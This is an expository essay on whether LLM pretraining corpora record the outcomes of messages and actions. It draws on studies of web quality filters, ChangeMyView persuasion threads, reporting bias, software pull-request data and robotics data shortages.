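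In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting records of consequences. They scored 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, for features of storytelling. These features include event density, the number of events per token, and causal density, the fraction of pairs of neighbouring events in which the first caused the second or made it possible. In their example, walking into an interview room enables the narrator to notice how large the panel is.

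Their definition counts something as an event only if it happened, at a particular time, to someone or something, which rules out hypothetical, negated and future events. Most of a recipe would presumably not qualify, so this measure avoids confusing instructions with results.

When Johnson and colleagues drew passages to train their classifier for causal links, only 35% contained two or more events. The other 65% therefore couldn't report both an action and an event that followed from it within three sentences. The share without both may be higher in raw web text, because the sampling favoured stories. Three quarters of the full dataset came from passages that another classifier had already judged likely to be narrative. Longer passages would contain more complete records, since outcomes often appear several paragraphs after the action.

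The study cannot show how often text records the effects of messages compared with the results of actions, because it counts both a lawyer's speech that sways a jury and a ball that breaks a window as one event causing another.

### What cleaning adds and removes

Before training, developers usually pass web text through a quality filter, a program that scores each document and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value, based on ratings originally made by a Llama model. DCLM-fasttext scores them by how closely they resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The figures are percentages of tokens.

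| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| **All reply pages** | **11.0** | **5.8** | **16.2** |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Customer support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Documentation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **All instruction pages** | **5.0** | **8.9** | **7.0** |
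| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

FineWeb-Edu reverses the balance, leaving 1.5 times as much text in instructions as in replies. DCLM-fasttext leaves 2.3 times as much in replies as in instructions, which is unsurprising for a filter trained on conversations. The imbalance therefore depends partly on which filter developers choose, often without considering this effect, and two models trained on the same crawl may have had opposite mixtures in their training data.

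Wettig and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each filtered set. The model trained on more replies scored 50.7% on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about how people act and feel, against 47.9% for the model trained on more tutorials. It also scored slightly higher on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, at 70.5% against 69.9%. The Social IQa result fits the claim, but the PIQA result doesn't, since the model trained on more tutorials should have done better there. The filtered sets also differ in topic and style, and the models are tiny by current standards, so neither result is strong evidence.

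Developers can also set the proportions directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mix for two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The recommended mix contained 20.3% tutorials and 6.2% comment sections. Wettig and colleagues warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

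Text also disappears at earlier stages, first during extraction, when a program pulls readable text out of a web page's code. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that the team behind the FineWeb corpus used an extractor called trafilatura, while the team behind the DCLM corpus preferred resiliparse, which ran eight times faster and kept about 10% more text. Whether that extra text includes readers' comments matters a good deal here, because an extractor that keeps an article but drops its comments preserves a message and discards the record of its effect. Counting page formats would not reveal this loss.

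Corpus builders then filter the text by rules of thumb. C4, an influential corpus from 2019, kept only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark. Freeburg writes about the headings this rule deleted, but commands and program output seldom end in a full stop either, and neither do many casual replies. C4 also excluded any page containing a curly bracket, which removed a lot of program code and everything else on those pages.

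Later pipelines filter code less strictly. Hojel and colleagues exempt pages that look like mathematics or programming from a rule that rejects text if more than 60% of its words contain no letters. Every page must still pass limits on repetition, including a rule that rejects a page if repeated ten-word phrases make up more than half of its characters. A server log that repeats nearly the same line a thousand times would probably fail, even though the one line that differs may record the outcome worth learning.

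Some filters select against both kinds of record. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that filters based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, favour pages that resemble Wikipedia and penalise conversation, code and technical writing.

### Books, social media and code

Web pages are only part of a training mix, and the other parts have changed a lot. An early example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) analysed a public copy of this data and found considerably more news and political argument than in Wikipedia or a crawl of British websites. In political argument, people try to change each other's minds. The upvotes were a sign of how readers took each page, but OpenAI used them only to select pages and did not include them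 in the training data.

Social media conversations made up half of the training text for Google's 2022 model PaLM, about six times the share that comment sections made up in the web sample.

Books, by contrast, have become a smaller share of training text. By Freeburg's account, they made up about 15% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, 4.5% of the mix for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Novels and histories describe at length what people did and what happened next, so this decline removes records of both the effects of messages and the results of actions. The outcomes in novels are invented, though, and a model may learn more from them about plots than about real life.

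The code in training data usually comes from dedicated collections. The Stack v2, one of the largest open ones, draws on 104.2 million repositories, which are folders that hold a project's files. Hojel and colleagues used its Python files for half of one test model's training data, so code can easily take up a larger share than all the comment sections on the web. But a source file records only what a programmer wrote, not what happened when the program ran.

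Other material from the same sites comes closer to recording results. A commit stores a change to a program, usually with a line explaining it. An issue thread contains reports of faults and discussion of how to fix them, so it records both replies and results. A notebook stores pieces of code with their output underneath. Developers can take only the source files from repositories, as Hojel and colleagues did, so the number of repositories in a collection is a poor guide to how much of this other material a model is trained on.

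The training mixes behind today's leading models are unknown. Hojel and colleagues observe that even companies that release a model's weights rarely disclose its training data, and that disclosure is becoming less common. Developers now also manufacture action traces, as the makers of IQuest-Q1 did, so a current model's training may contain far more traces than any crawl of the web, especially in its later stages. The published counts are best read as evidence about the text people have written, which is what the claim concerns, and only loosely as evidence about what a particular model has learned from.

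### A study that would count the records

Researchers could get the missing count by annotating an open corpus. Idahl and colleagues have already labelled three billion documents for 18 properties, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and type of content. None of these properties covers whether a document reports an outcome.

The passages would need to be longer than three sentences, perhaps 500 tokens, because a repair and its result may be a page apart. In each passage, annotators would mark every action or message and any outcome that the text attributes to it. They would note whether the outcome was a communicative effect, an environmental consequence or both. They would also assess how detailed and accurate the record is, and whether it shows anyone trying something else in the same situation. They would need to mark the exact words because the claim is about shares of text, and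 an outcome of twenty words may sit inside a post of two thousand.

Action traces may be too rare to study with a simple random sample. If they filled 0.05% of the corpus, as in the invented example, a random draw of 25,000 passages would contain only about a dozen. The team would have to oversample sources where traces are likely, such as computing forums, data files and notebooks, and weight the results to match the corpus's true proportions.

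An automatic classifier would need similar care. Suppose it found every trace but also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary passages. If traces made up 0.05% of all passages, it would flag about twenty ordinary passages for each real trace. People would have to check a sample of the flagged passages and correct the total.

The rest could follow the method of Johnson and colleagues, who labelled about 400 passages by hand, had a language model label 25,000, and trained small classifiers on those labels to classify 13 million. Their human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.68 on the order of events and the links between them, which was higher than the agreement among the people who labelled whole pages for Hojel and colleagues. The language model's kappa against the human labels was lower, at 0.56, so some accuracy was lost with each step towards scale.

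Labeling the documents would take little computing power. The largest model that Idahl and colleagues built, with four billion parameters, labels a million documents in 10.3 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so ten million would take a little over four days. Most of the expense would be in writing clear definitions and paying people to apply them.

Counting records would give corpus share, but measuring outcome density would also require estimating how much information each outcome adds. A language model would read each passage up to the outcome and assign probabilities to a short list of possible outcomes. If it gave the actual outcome a probability of p, the text supplied −log₂ p bits by revealing it. A model that often gave high probabilities to wrong outcomes would inflate the total, so the team would have to check that, for example, outcomes given a 25% chance occurred about a quarter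 of the time.

The team should run the count on the same crawl before and after each quality filter, and on a code collection that includes issue threads and notebooks. It should take the largest samples from blogs and news, because they make up almost a third of the cleaned web text, and even a modest lean there toward one kind of consequence would determine which kind people write about more overall.

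## What does a reply reveal about whether a message worked?

A reply is good evidence of how someone understood a message and how they chose to react publicly. It is much weaker evidence that the message changed their mind, and it rarely shows what they did next. Reply pages make up about 11% of cleaned web text, so training text contains many reactions to messages, but it may contain far fewer cases where a message changed someone's mind.

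### Understanding shows in the next turn

The best case for treating replies as evidence of whether a message worked comes from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recordings of ordinary talk. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson argued in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974) that taking turns obliges people to show each other how they have understood what they heard. Anyone who may want to speak next has to listen, if only to find out whether the speaker is about to pick them. Listeners normally take what the next person says as a response to the previous turn, so someone who apologises, for example, has treated that turn as a complaint.

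In one of their transcripts, a speaker mentions that Maybelle is taking the week off and looked rather tired. The listener supposes that Maybelle has been working pretty steadily. The first speaker agrees and adds that Maybelle has had some difficult cases. The listener's remark shows what he or she inferred, and the answer confirms it. If the inference had been wrong, the first speaker could have corrected it at once.

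Sacks and colleagues called this a proof procedure. The next speaker's response shows how that speaker understood the previous turn, so a researcher doesn't have to guess what the turn meant to the people present. Sacks and colleagues contrasted conversation with literary and other texts in this respect. The same property makes dialogue unusually well annotated as training data for a language model, since nearly every turn is followed by an interpretation from someone who had reason to get it right.

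The argument applies less well to the web, because nobody has to answer a forum post and some people answer after reading only the title. But forum software records which message a reply belongs to, so even a reply that arrives three days later can be matched to its message.

### From understanding to behaviour

Suppose a woman emails her brother to say that he should have his chimney swept before winter, and he writes back, "You're right, I'll ring someone this week." His reply is excellent evidence of uptake, meaning that he understood what she wanted. It also records his expressed reaction in full, because the reaction consists of those words. It is weaker evidence that his belief changed, since he may have thought so all along. The only evidence it gives of changed behaviour is his promise to ring someone.

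To find out whether his belief changed, his sister would need to know what he thought before her email and ask him again some weeks later. To find out whether he acted, she would need the sweep's receipt. Such evidence often exists, but seldom in the same thread as the message. Hackenburg and colleagues could not have got their results from transcripts alone either, so they surveyed the participants.

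### A forum that records changed minds

The best natural record of persuasion is probably ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit that opened in January 2013. A poster states an opinion, explains it in at least 500 characters, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard.

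In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected 20,626 discussions from the forum's first 32 months, containing about 1.26 million posts and replies. The average discussion had 54 replies. In about 70% of the discussions where challengers wrote at least ten replies and the poster wrote at least one, nobody changed the poster's mind. Posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average.

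If those rates held throughout, there was about one delta for every 120 replies. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, studied seven years of the forum and found a higher success rate, with deltas in 47% of nearly 40,000 posts. Their sample had about 61 comments per post, so at 1.5 deltas per successful post, the ratio would be closer to one delta for every 85 comments. On either estimate, roughly 1% of comments earned a delta.

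Learning whether an event with a 1% chance happened gives about 0.08 bits on average. If a comment averages 100 tokens, which is a guess, the deltas supply about 0.0008 bits per token about who changed whose mind. That is a tenth of the density of the persuasive exchanges in the invented example. Posters reveal more about their views than the delta alone shows, but this forum is designed to record persuasion, and ordinary comment sections, where nobody has to declare an outcome, presumably supply much less.

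On ChangeMyView, unlike in most text, several people try to change the same person's mind about the same thing. Tan and colleagues therefore paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion that opened in similar words. The successful ones tended to be longer, include more links, and share less vocabulary with the original post. A statistical model that used only measures of how a reply's wording overlapped with the post's picked the successful one in 65% of new pairs, compared with 60% for a model based on the words in the reply.

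Newer language models also had difficulty with this task. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, tested three open models on pairs from the same collection. Without further training, the models chose the winner between 57% and 65% of the time. A classifier trained on the pairs, using a language model's ratings of how interesting, positive or truthful each reply seemed, reached about 82%. The replies evidently contain more clues to success than the three open models could use.

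A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with a better chance of a delta, but after five rounds the chance was close to zero. In 129 cases where a challenger replied six times or more, none earned a delta. By the argument from conversation analysis, these long exchanges should be the richest record of how two people understand each other, yet they contain almost no changed minds.

### What a delta measures

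In *Change My View?* (2026), Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia examined 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from Tan's collection. They cut each discussion off partway and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3 how likely the poster was to award a delta. The forecasts were slightly worse than a baseline forecast based on the overall success rate, even after they were adjusted using some known outcomes. The early replies may have contained few signs of the outcome, or these fairly old models may have missed them.

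Freeborn and colleagues also had a language model label the strategies in each reply. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta. Replies that attacked the poster's assumptions or changed the subject were less likely to earn one, and those that appealed to logic and evidence were slightly less likely to.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that persuaders who made more factual claims changed attitudes more. The people and topics differed, and Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may count a mere mention of evidence as a use of it. The two projects also measured different things. Participants in the experiments moved a slider in a survey, whereas a poster on ChangeMyView publicly gives an opponent an award, which is easier to do graciously when the opponent has just conceded something. A model trained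 on these threads might learn what gets people to acknowledge a point, which is useful to a persuader but not quite the same as learning what changes minds.

Deltas can overstate or understate how much a poster's view changed. Posters may award one for a partial change, so a delta can mean anything from a reversal to a small qualification, and they award none for a change that they keep to themselves or notice a month later. Hoang and colleagues therefore treat belief change and acknowledged persuasion separately. They fitted a formula to changes measured in a second dataset, where people stated how strongly they believed something before and after reading a message. When they applied the formula to the pairs from ChangeMyView, it picked the winner only 54% to 64% of the time. The difference between changing a belief and acknowledging the change may not entirely explain the poor match, because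 the formula relied on a language model's ratings and the messages came from a quite different setting.

Despite these faults, researchers keep returning to the same threads. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) and *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, both rely on Tan's collection, as do Hoang's and Freeborn's teams. Its newest discussions are from 2015, when the forum was a fraction of its later size. Convenience explains some of this, but going back a decade for data also suggests that text marking who persuaded whom is rare.

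### Readers who do not answer

Most members of most online communities read without writing anything. Researchers call them lurkers, and a thread doesn't show how it affected them. A post could persuade a thousand readers and annoy ten, and if only the annoyed ones replied, the post would look like a failure in the thread.

People who reply to a message are not a fair sample of those who read it. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. In two of the communities, members could earn $2 for each day they commented. Even so, 189 of the 520 wrote nothing, and the other 331 wrote 5,819 comments. Weekly surveys reached some of the silent members, who found the discussions more toxic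 and less respectful than the commenters did. Among commenters, though, those who found the discussions most toxic wrote the most.

People's opinions also affect whether they stay silent. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) surveyed members of twelve political and social communities on Reddit and received 439 responses. People who believed they held a minority view kept it to themselves 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post it as people who thought most members agreed with them. They were also less willing to upvote posts that shared a minority view, so vote counts may have the same bias. In r/politics, a forum for American political news, 74.4% of the content that members shared leaned liberal, but only 58.6% of active members described themselves that way.

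If an argument moves someone towards an unpopular opinion, they have a reason to keep quiet about it. Someone moved towards the popular opinion can safely say so, and the thread will therefore make arguments for the majority view look more effective than they were.

A larger corpus would not fix this, because the same kinds of people would be missing from it. The problem may even be worst for popular messages. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news stories, found that participation became more unequal as a story became more popular and was most unequal for political news.

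### After the thread ends

A delta usually records what somebody thought soon after reading an argument, when the effect is likely to be largest. Most of the attitude change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months, but people rarely return to a forum thread to report that their opinion has shifted back.

Tan and colleagues left open whether changed attitudes led to changed behaviour. To study this, Petruzzellis and colleagues had to gather what ChangeMyView posters wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after their posts. Those who had given a delta were more likely to join or abandon certain political communities. For example, they were about 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

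People whose politics were already shifting may have been more inclined both to award deltas and to leave, so the arguments need not have caused the departures. The only behaviour the study measured was further commenting, so it doesn't show any effect on votes, purchases or friendships. A web crawl might well contain the same later comments, but if they appear as separate documents without usernames, a model cannot connect them to the argument that preceded them.

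The original posts gave some evidence about later behaviour. A classifier that used only the text of a post predicted which communities its author would join or leave about as well as one that used the author's commenting history. Neither did well, with average precision of 0.20 and 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### The case that training text omits effects

Khandelwal and colleagues, from Adobe and three universities, argue that the main thing missing from training text is what receivers do, such as clicking, sharing or buying. They propose adding this behaviour to the text as extra tokens beside each message.

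Behaviour data would also solve much of the problem of silent readers, because it records people who never comment but still open emails, skip songs and stop watching videos. People also do not click to be polite.

To test the idea, Khandelwal and colleagues assembled over 40,000 YouTube videos and 168 million tweets from about 10,000 company accounts. They turned each video into text, scene by scene. The text for each scene included the speech, a description of the picture, and a number for how often viewers replayed it. After the scenes came the video's views and the percentage of viewers who liked it. They then trained Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, to predict behaviour from content and content from behaviour.

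In 2023, the trained model predicted the ratio of likes to views with an R² of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored −0.01 after seeing ten worked examples. The trained model was also right 74% of the time about whether a company's later tweets would get many likes or few, compared with 59% for GPT-3.5.

Other results from the same paper are weaker. One task was to predict how often viewers replayed particular scenes. Given the figures for the surrounding scenes, the trained model came within five points (out of 100) for up to 65% of randomly hidden ones, compared with 38% for GPT-4. When every figure was hidden, the trained model scored 17%, GPT-4 14% and random guessing 10%. Much of the trained model's advantage must therefore have come from interpolating between neighbouring scenes. On a separate benchmark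 about the popularity of long videos, GPT-3.5 made smaller errors than the trained model, despite having no training on behaviour data for the task.

### Clicks, likes and newer models

In later work, models that have learned from behaviour have continued to outperform models that have not. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could tell which of two tweets got more engagement. GPT-4 was right 55% to 56% of the time when given ten examples, while a trained 13-billion-parameter model was right 76% to 78% of the time. But companies do not post tweets at random, so a model can score well by recognising a product launch or a holiday without learning anything about wording.

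Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, removed that problem by using randomised tests from the news site Upworthy, which had shown different readers different headlines for the same article. They asked models to pick the headline with more clicks in 2,892 pairs. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.7% of the time before training on clicks from earlier tests and 86.5% afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right 72.1% of the time without such training. A simple statistical classifier fitted to 4,928 earlier pairs reached about 75%.

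In one of the pairs, both untrained models made a sensible guess that was wrong. They picked the headline "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", which drew clicks from 0.27% of the readers who saw it. The other headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree.", drew 1.20%. The small model tended to pick headlines with questions, although questions reduced clicks.

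These results support a moderate version of the argument by Khandelwal and colleagues. A model with only ordinary training predicted what readers would do well above chance, at 72%, but a simple classifier trained on a few thousand recorded outcomes did better. The benefit of training on outcomes also depends on the behaviour being predicted. Jung and An found a gain of 20 points for likes on short videos. For clicks on news stories, training only matched a model without that training that was given the reader's history, and no method based on text alone did much better than chance at predicting how long people watched.

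None of this is persuasion in the full sense, since readers may click on a headline that irritates them, and a like can mean anything from agreement to friendship. Behaviour logs show what people did but not what they understood or believed, which is roughly the opposite of the defect in replies. These logs also tend to stay inside companies and rarely appear on public web pages. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) describes turning a service's own logs, including watch durations and titles, into text so that a model can learn to predict whether a user will play or ignore a row of recommendations.

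### What the corpora keep

The argument about what corpora lose is too broad because it includes replies. The Enron archive gives each email's sender, recipient, date and text, according to *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024). Anyone could therefore match a request to a later answer if the archive contains both. A model that reads the emails one by one in no particular order would miss many of those matches, except where the answer quotes the request.

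Khandelwal and colleagues cite Pythia, a family of open models, as an example of training without data on receivers' actions. Its developers trained it on *The Pile* (2021), which includes discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, with each comment's author and text in order of reply. The criticism is mostly fair if it means that the training data contains few replies, but not if it means that the data leaves out their content.

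*The Pile* selected those discussions in a way that favours messages that got a response. It used only stories with at least one comment, and from each top-level comment it followed the chain of replies downwards, choosing at every step the reply with the most direct replies. This left out every story with no comments, even though getting no response is the most common result of posting something and a model of audiences ought to learn when to expect it.

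Some corpora preserve readers' judgements indirectly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) puts each question from the Stack Exchange websites in one document with its answers and all the comments on them. The accepted answer, which the asker marked as best, comes first, and the rest are sorted by votes. The documents omit the vote counts, but a model could in principle learn from the order which answers readers preferred.

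Public text therefore contains many reactions to messages but few records of whether those messages persuaded anyone, which narrows the claim about pretraining. We can safely say that text records a great deal about how people understand and answer one another, but it's harder to say that it records persuasion better than it records the results of actions. When somebody with a broken pump writes "that fixed it, thanks" on a repair forum, the reply shows both that the advice was good and that the pump now runs. Political threads produce far more replies, but those replies seldom show as clearly whether an argument worked.

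## What does writing leave out about the results of actions?

Writers tend to leave out results that a reader could guess. When they describe a job they did, they usually omit the failed attempts, and they cannot put into words some of what their hands did. Some texts do record all of this, mostly for work that people do by typing. Such texts are scarcest for handling objects and using office software, and AI developers now spend a lot of money on recordings of both.

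### Results too obvious to mention

Reporting bias is the tendency of writers to mention what is notable and omit what readers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by counting phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, so a program that used mentions to estimate how often things happen would estimate that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time".

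In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. (The ratio is rough, because the text covers other years and countries as well.)

Some of Gordon and Van Durme's examples concern the results of actions. Hardly anyone writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because owning the book is certain to follow. People do write "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because crashes differ in how much damage they do. Importance matters as well as surprise. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. Gordon and Van Durme did not count how often text omits an outcome. An action and its result often appear in different sentences, which makes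 them hard to match on a large scale.

These omissions matter when training a model, because how much information a result carries depends on what the reader already expects. A sentence reporting that a dropped glass fell adds almost nothing to a text's outcome density for an adult, who already expects it to fall. A model at the start of pretraining can't yet predict the fall, and people don't bother to write the sentences that would train it to.

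Reporting bias also distorts the relative frequency of the results that people do write about. Suppose, for illustration, that a command works 97% of the time, and that people post about one in ten failures and one in a thousand successes. About three quarters of the posted results would then be failures. A model trained on the posts could describe each kind of failure accurately and still badly overestimate how often the command fails.

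In other settings, people over-report success. "Won the race" occurred more than six times as often as "lost the race" in the web text, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

Text implies some of the missing knowledge without stating it. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do break, and Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for sentences of this kind. A language model's training data includes such sentences even without a targeted search, and inferring what the writer had expected helps the model predict what follows the "but".

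### Do models see past the bias?

Colour is a convenient test of whether language models overcome the bias, because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models were worse at recovering an object's colour when text reports that colour misleadingly. Training on images as well as text reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues put similar questions to much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias when trained on text alone.

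Events seem harder than colours for models to learn from text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two apart. According to the paper, earlier studies suggest that models only partly overcome this bias.

The most pessimistic results come from image captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge web collection, give any real information about what comes before or after the moment in the picture. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black". Someone captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall. Open models trained on such captions scored on average 54 points below people on tests of time, position, counting and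 negation, and making the models or datasets larger did not close the gap.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour was the easier case because black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, so learning about one helps with the other. The scene before a game, by contrast, looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Results of actions probably also vary too much for one case to help much with another, since what happens when someone pulls a lever depends on the lever. However, the scaling tests used OpenCLIP, a family of models that match pictures to captions and are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Captions also have less room than paragraphs to describe outcomes. The study is good evidence that collecting more text of the same kind leaves the same things out, but it shows little about how much today's best models still fail to infer.

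It also found that annotators supplied the unstated information when the instructions asked for it. People can therefore state at least this kind of missing information, but they normally see no reason to.

### Lost attempts

A retelling of a job leaves out whatever did not lead to the result. This is easiest to see in software, where projects publish changes as pull requests, which are proposals that maintainers review and may merge into the program. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project to train coding models, points out that a pull request shows which files changed but not how the developer found them, what else the developer read first, or how failed tests shaped later versions. Some messages attached to individual changes say only "fix" or "update", and the daVinci team had another language model write fuller ones.

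The team's data show that genuine results are much harder to get than a plausible sequence of steps. From about ten million pull requests, the team assembled 68.6 billion tokens in which an agent appears to find the right files, read them and edit them. The edits and their order are real, but there is no output from tests run after an edit. To get that output, the team had to set up working copies of projects and run an agent in them, which yielded 3.1 billion tokens.

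Other developers have tried to add the missing detours. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes simulated sessions in which the agent opens a wrong file and then remarks that it doesn't need changing. The mistakes are made up, and presumably tidier than the ones programmers make. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is more faithful to real work because it arranges the saved versions of a file from oldest to newest. This recovers the intermediate versions somebody saved, but not what the programmer tried and undid between saves.

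Instructions leave out more about results than retellings do, because they need not describe an actual attempt. A recipe may give a baking time of forty minutes and show how the cake should turn out, but it does not record what happened when someone baked one. The only observed results on the page may be in readers' comments, such as "mine sank in the middle".

Writing also leaves out skills that nobody can put into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. An experienced baker knows by touch when the dough is ready but writes "knead until smooth". Gordon and Van Durme suggested that some basic knowledge, such as the fact that you can't grab what is out of reach, goes unstated because people are born with it or learn it by handling things before they can talk. Skills learned later can go unstated too. Careful instructions got more information from Kamath's annotators, but they would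 get much less from the baker, who has no words for how the dough feels.

Failures are also less likely to be published. Researchers are slower to write up experiments that found nothing, and journals are less keen to accept them. Similar filtering happens in software. The daVinci team used only pull requests that maintainers had merged, so its data left out the changes they rejected. The team did keep the runs in which its own agent failed.

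### One repair in three documents

Suppose a woman's Linux laptop joins the Wi-Fi but no web page will load. She sends a test signal to a numerical internet address and gets a reply. She tries again with a website's name, and the computer reports that it cannot find it. She restarts the network service, which prints nothing, and the same error comes back. She finds in a settings file that the laptop is sending its queries to a name server (a machine that turns names into numerical addresses) that no longer exists. She enters a different server's address and reconnects, and the pages load.

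Three kinds of document might relate to this repair: the manual page for the command that changes the server, a forum post she writes that evening, and the log of her terminal session.

| | Manual page | Forum post | Terminal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | Nothing | "Wi-Fi connects but nothing loads" | Some of it, in the output of her first commands |
| Steps | Every option the command accepts | The last one | Every command, in order |
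| Result of each step | Nothing | Only the final result | Everything printed, including the silence after the restart |
| Failed attempts | Nothing | "Tried restarting everything" | The restart and the error that followed it |
| Reasons | What each option is for | "Turned out to be the name server" | Nothing |

The log is by far the best record of consequences, but it is incomplete. It leaves out why she looked in the settings file. If she also unplugged the router for a minute, the log shows at most a pause. If she had made the change through the settings menu instead, there would be no log of it.

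The other two documents are also useful to a learner. Half the log is unintelligible without something like the manual page. The forum post links a symptom to its cause in two sentences, which may help another person with the same fault more than forty lines of output would. But the post doesn't show the middle of the job, when a restart changes nothing and she has to decide what to try next.

### Texts that keep the results

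Several kinds of writing come close to the terminal log, and some surpass it.

| Record | Detail per step | Are failures kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer notebooks | High: each piece of code with its output underneath | Seldom, because authors tidy up before sharing |
| Test and build logs | High: each check and its result, with error messages | Yes, since finding failures is their purpose |
| Bug threads | Uneven: pasted errors, suggestions, and sometimes "that worked" | Some, but many threads stop without a result |
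| Accident investigations | Very high for the events leading up to the accident | Yes, but uneventful operations are missing |
| Laboratory records | High: conditions and measurements for each run | Yes in the notebook, seldom in the published paper |
| Chess scores | Complete: the rules fix the position after every move | Yes, since every win is also somebody's loss |
| Text-game transcripts | Complete as far as the player can see: each command and the game's reply | Yes in raw transcripts, no in walkthroughs |

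Chess scores, which list the moves of a game, come closer to a perfect record of actions and their results than anything else people have written in quantity. A score doesn't need to describe the board, because anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct it from the moves. But a model can learn little from scores about cause and effect beyond the rules of chess. Text games cover more of life, including doors, lamps and keys, but an author decided what each action would do.

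Accident reports have the opposite weakness because they focus on failures. They describe real machines in great detail and trace how one event led to another better than almost any other prose. But by Gordon and Van Durme's figures, planes in the United States flew about 80 million miles for every crash in 2006, so a model that learned flying from these reports would know a lot about ice on wings but rather little about ordinary landings.

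The laboratory notebook may be the best record of ordinary physical work, but it tends to stay in the laboratory, and the resulting paper condenses it. Build logs are often public, but they are usually stored apart from the changes that caused the failures, so somebody has to match them up. In bug threads, some of that matching is already done. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* builds training documents from merged changes, the issues they fixed, the reviewers' discussion and, where available, the successive versions of the fix.

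Agents also add to the written record of actions and their results. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), researchers had agents explore code projects with ordinary terminal commands and published the traces of all 4,943 experiments. An example trace shows the agent's reasoning along with each command and its output, so it includes the reasons that the woman's terminal log left out.

Most records with good detail at every step come from software or from games whose moves are already symbols. The shortage is therefore mild for code, and a developer who wants more can run a program and save its output. Using office software leaves less of a record. A clerk may click through four menus and two warnings to correct an invoice, but the company keeps only the corrected invoice. Handling objects leaves the least, because none of it is text until somebody describes it, and a description omits nearly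 everything the fingers did.

### The robotics estimate

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimated the shortage of data for training robots. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model of language and vision. Robots need video combined with the commands sent to their motors. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data, collected by people steering robots by remote control. If people collected one year of data per year, matching the amount of text and images would take about 100,000 years.

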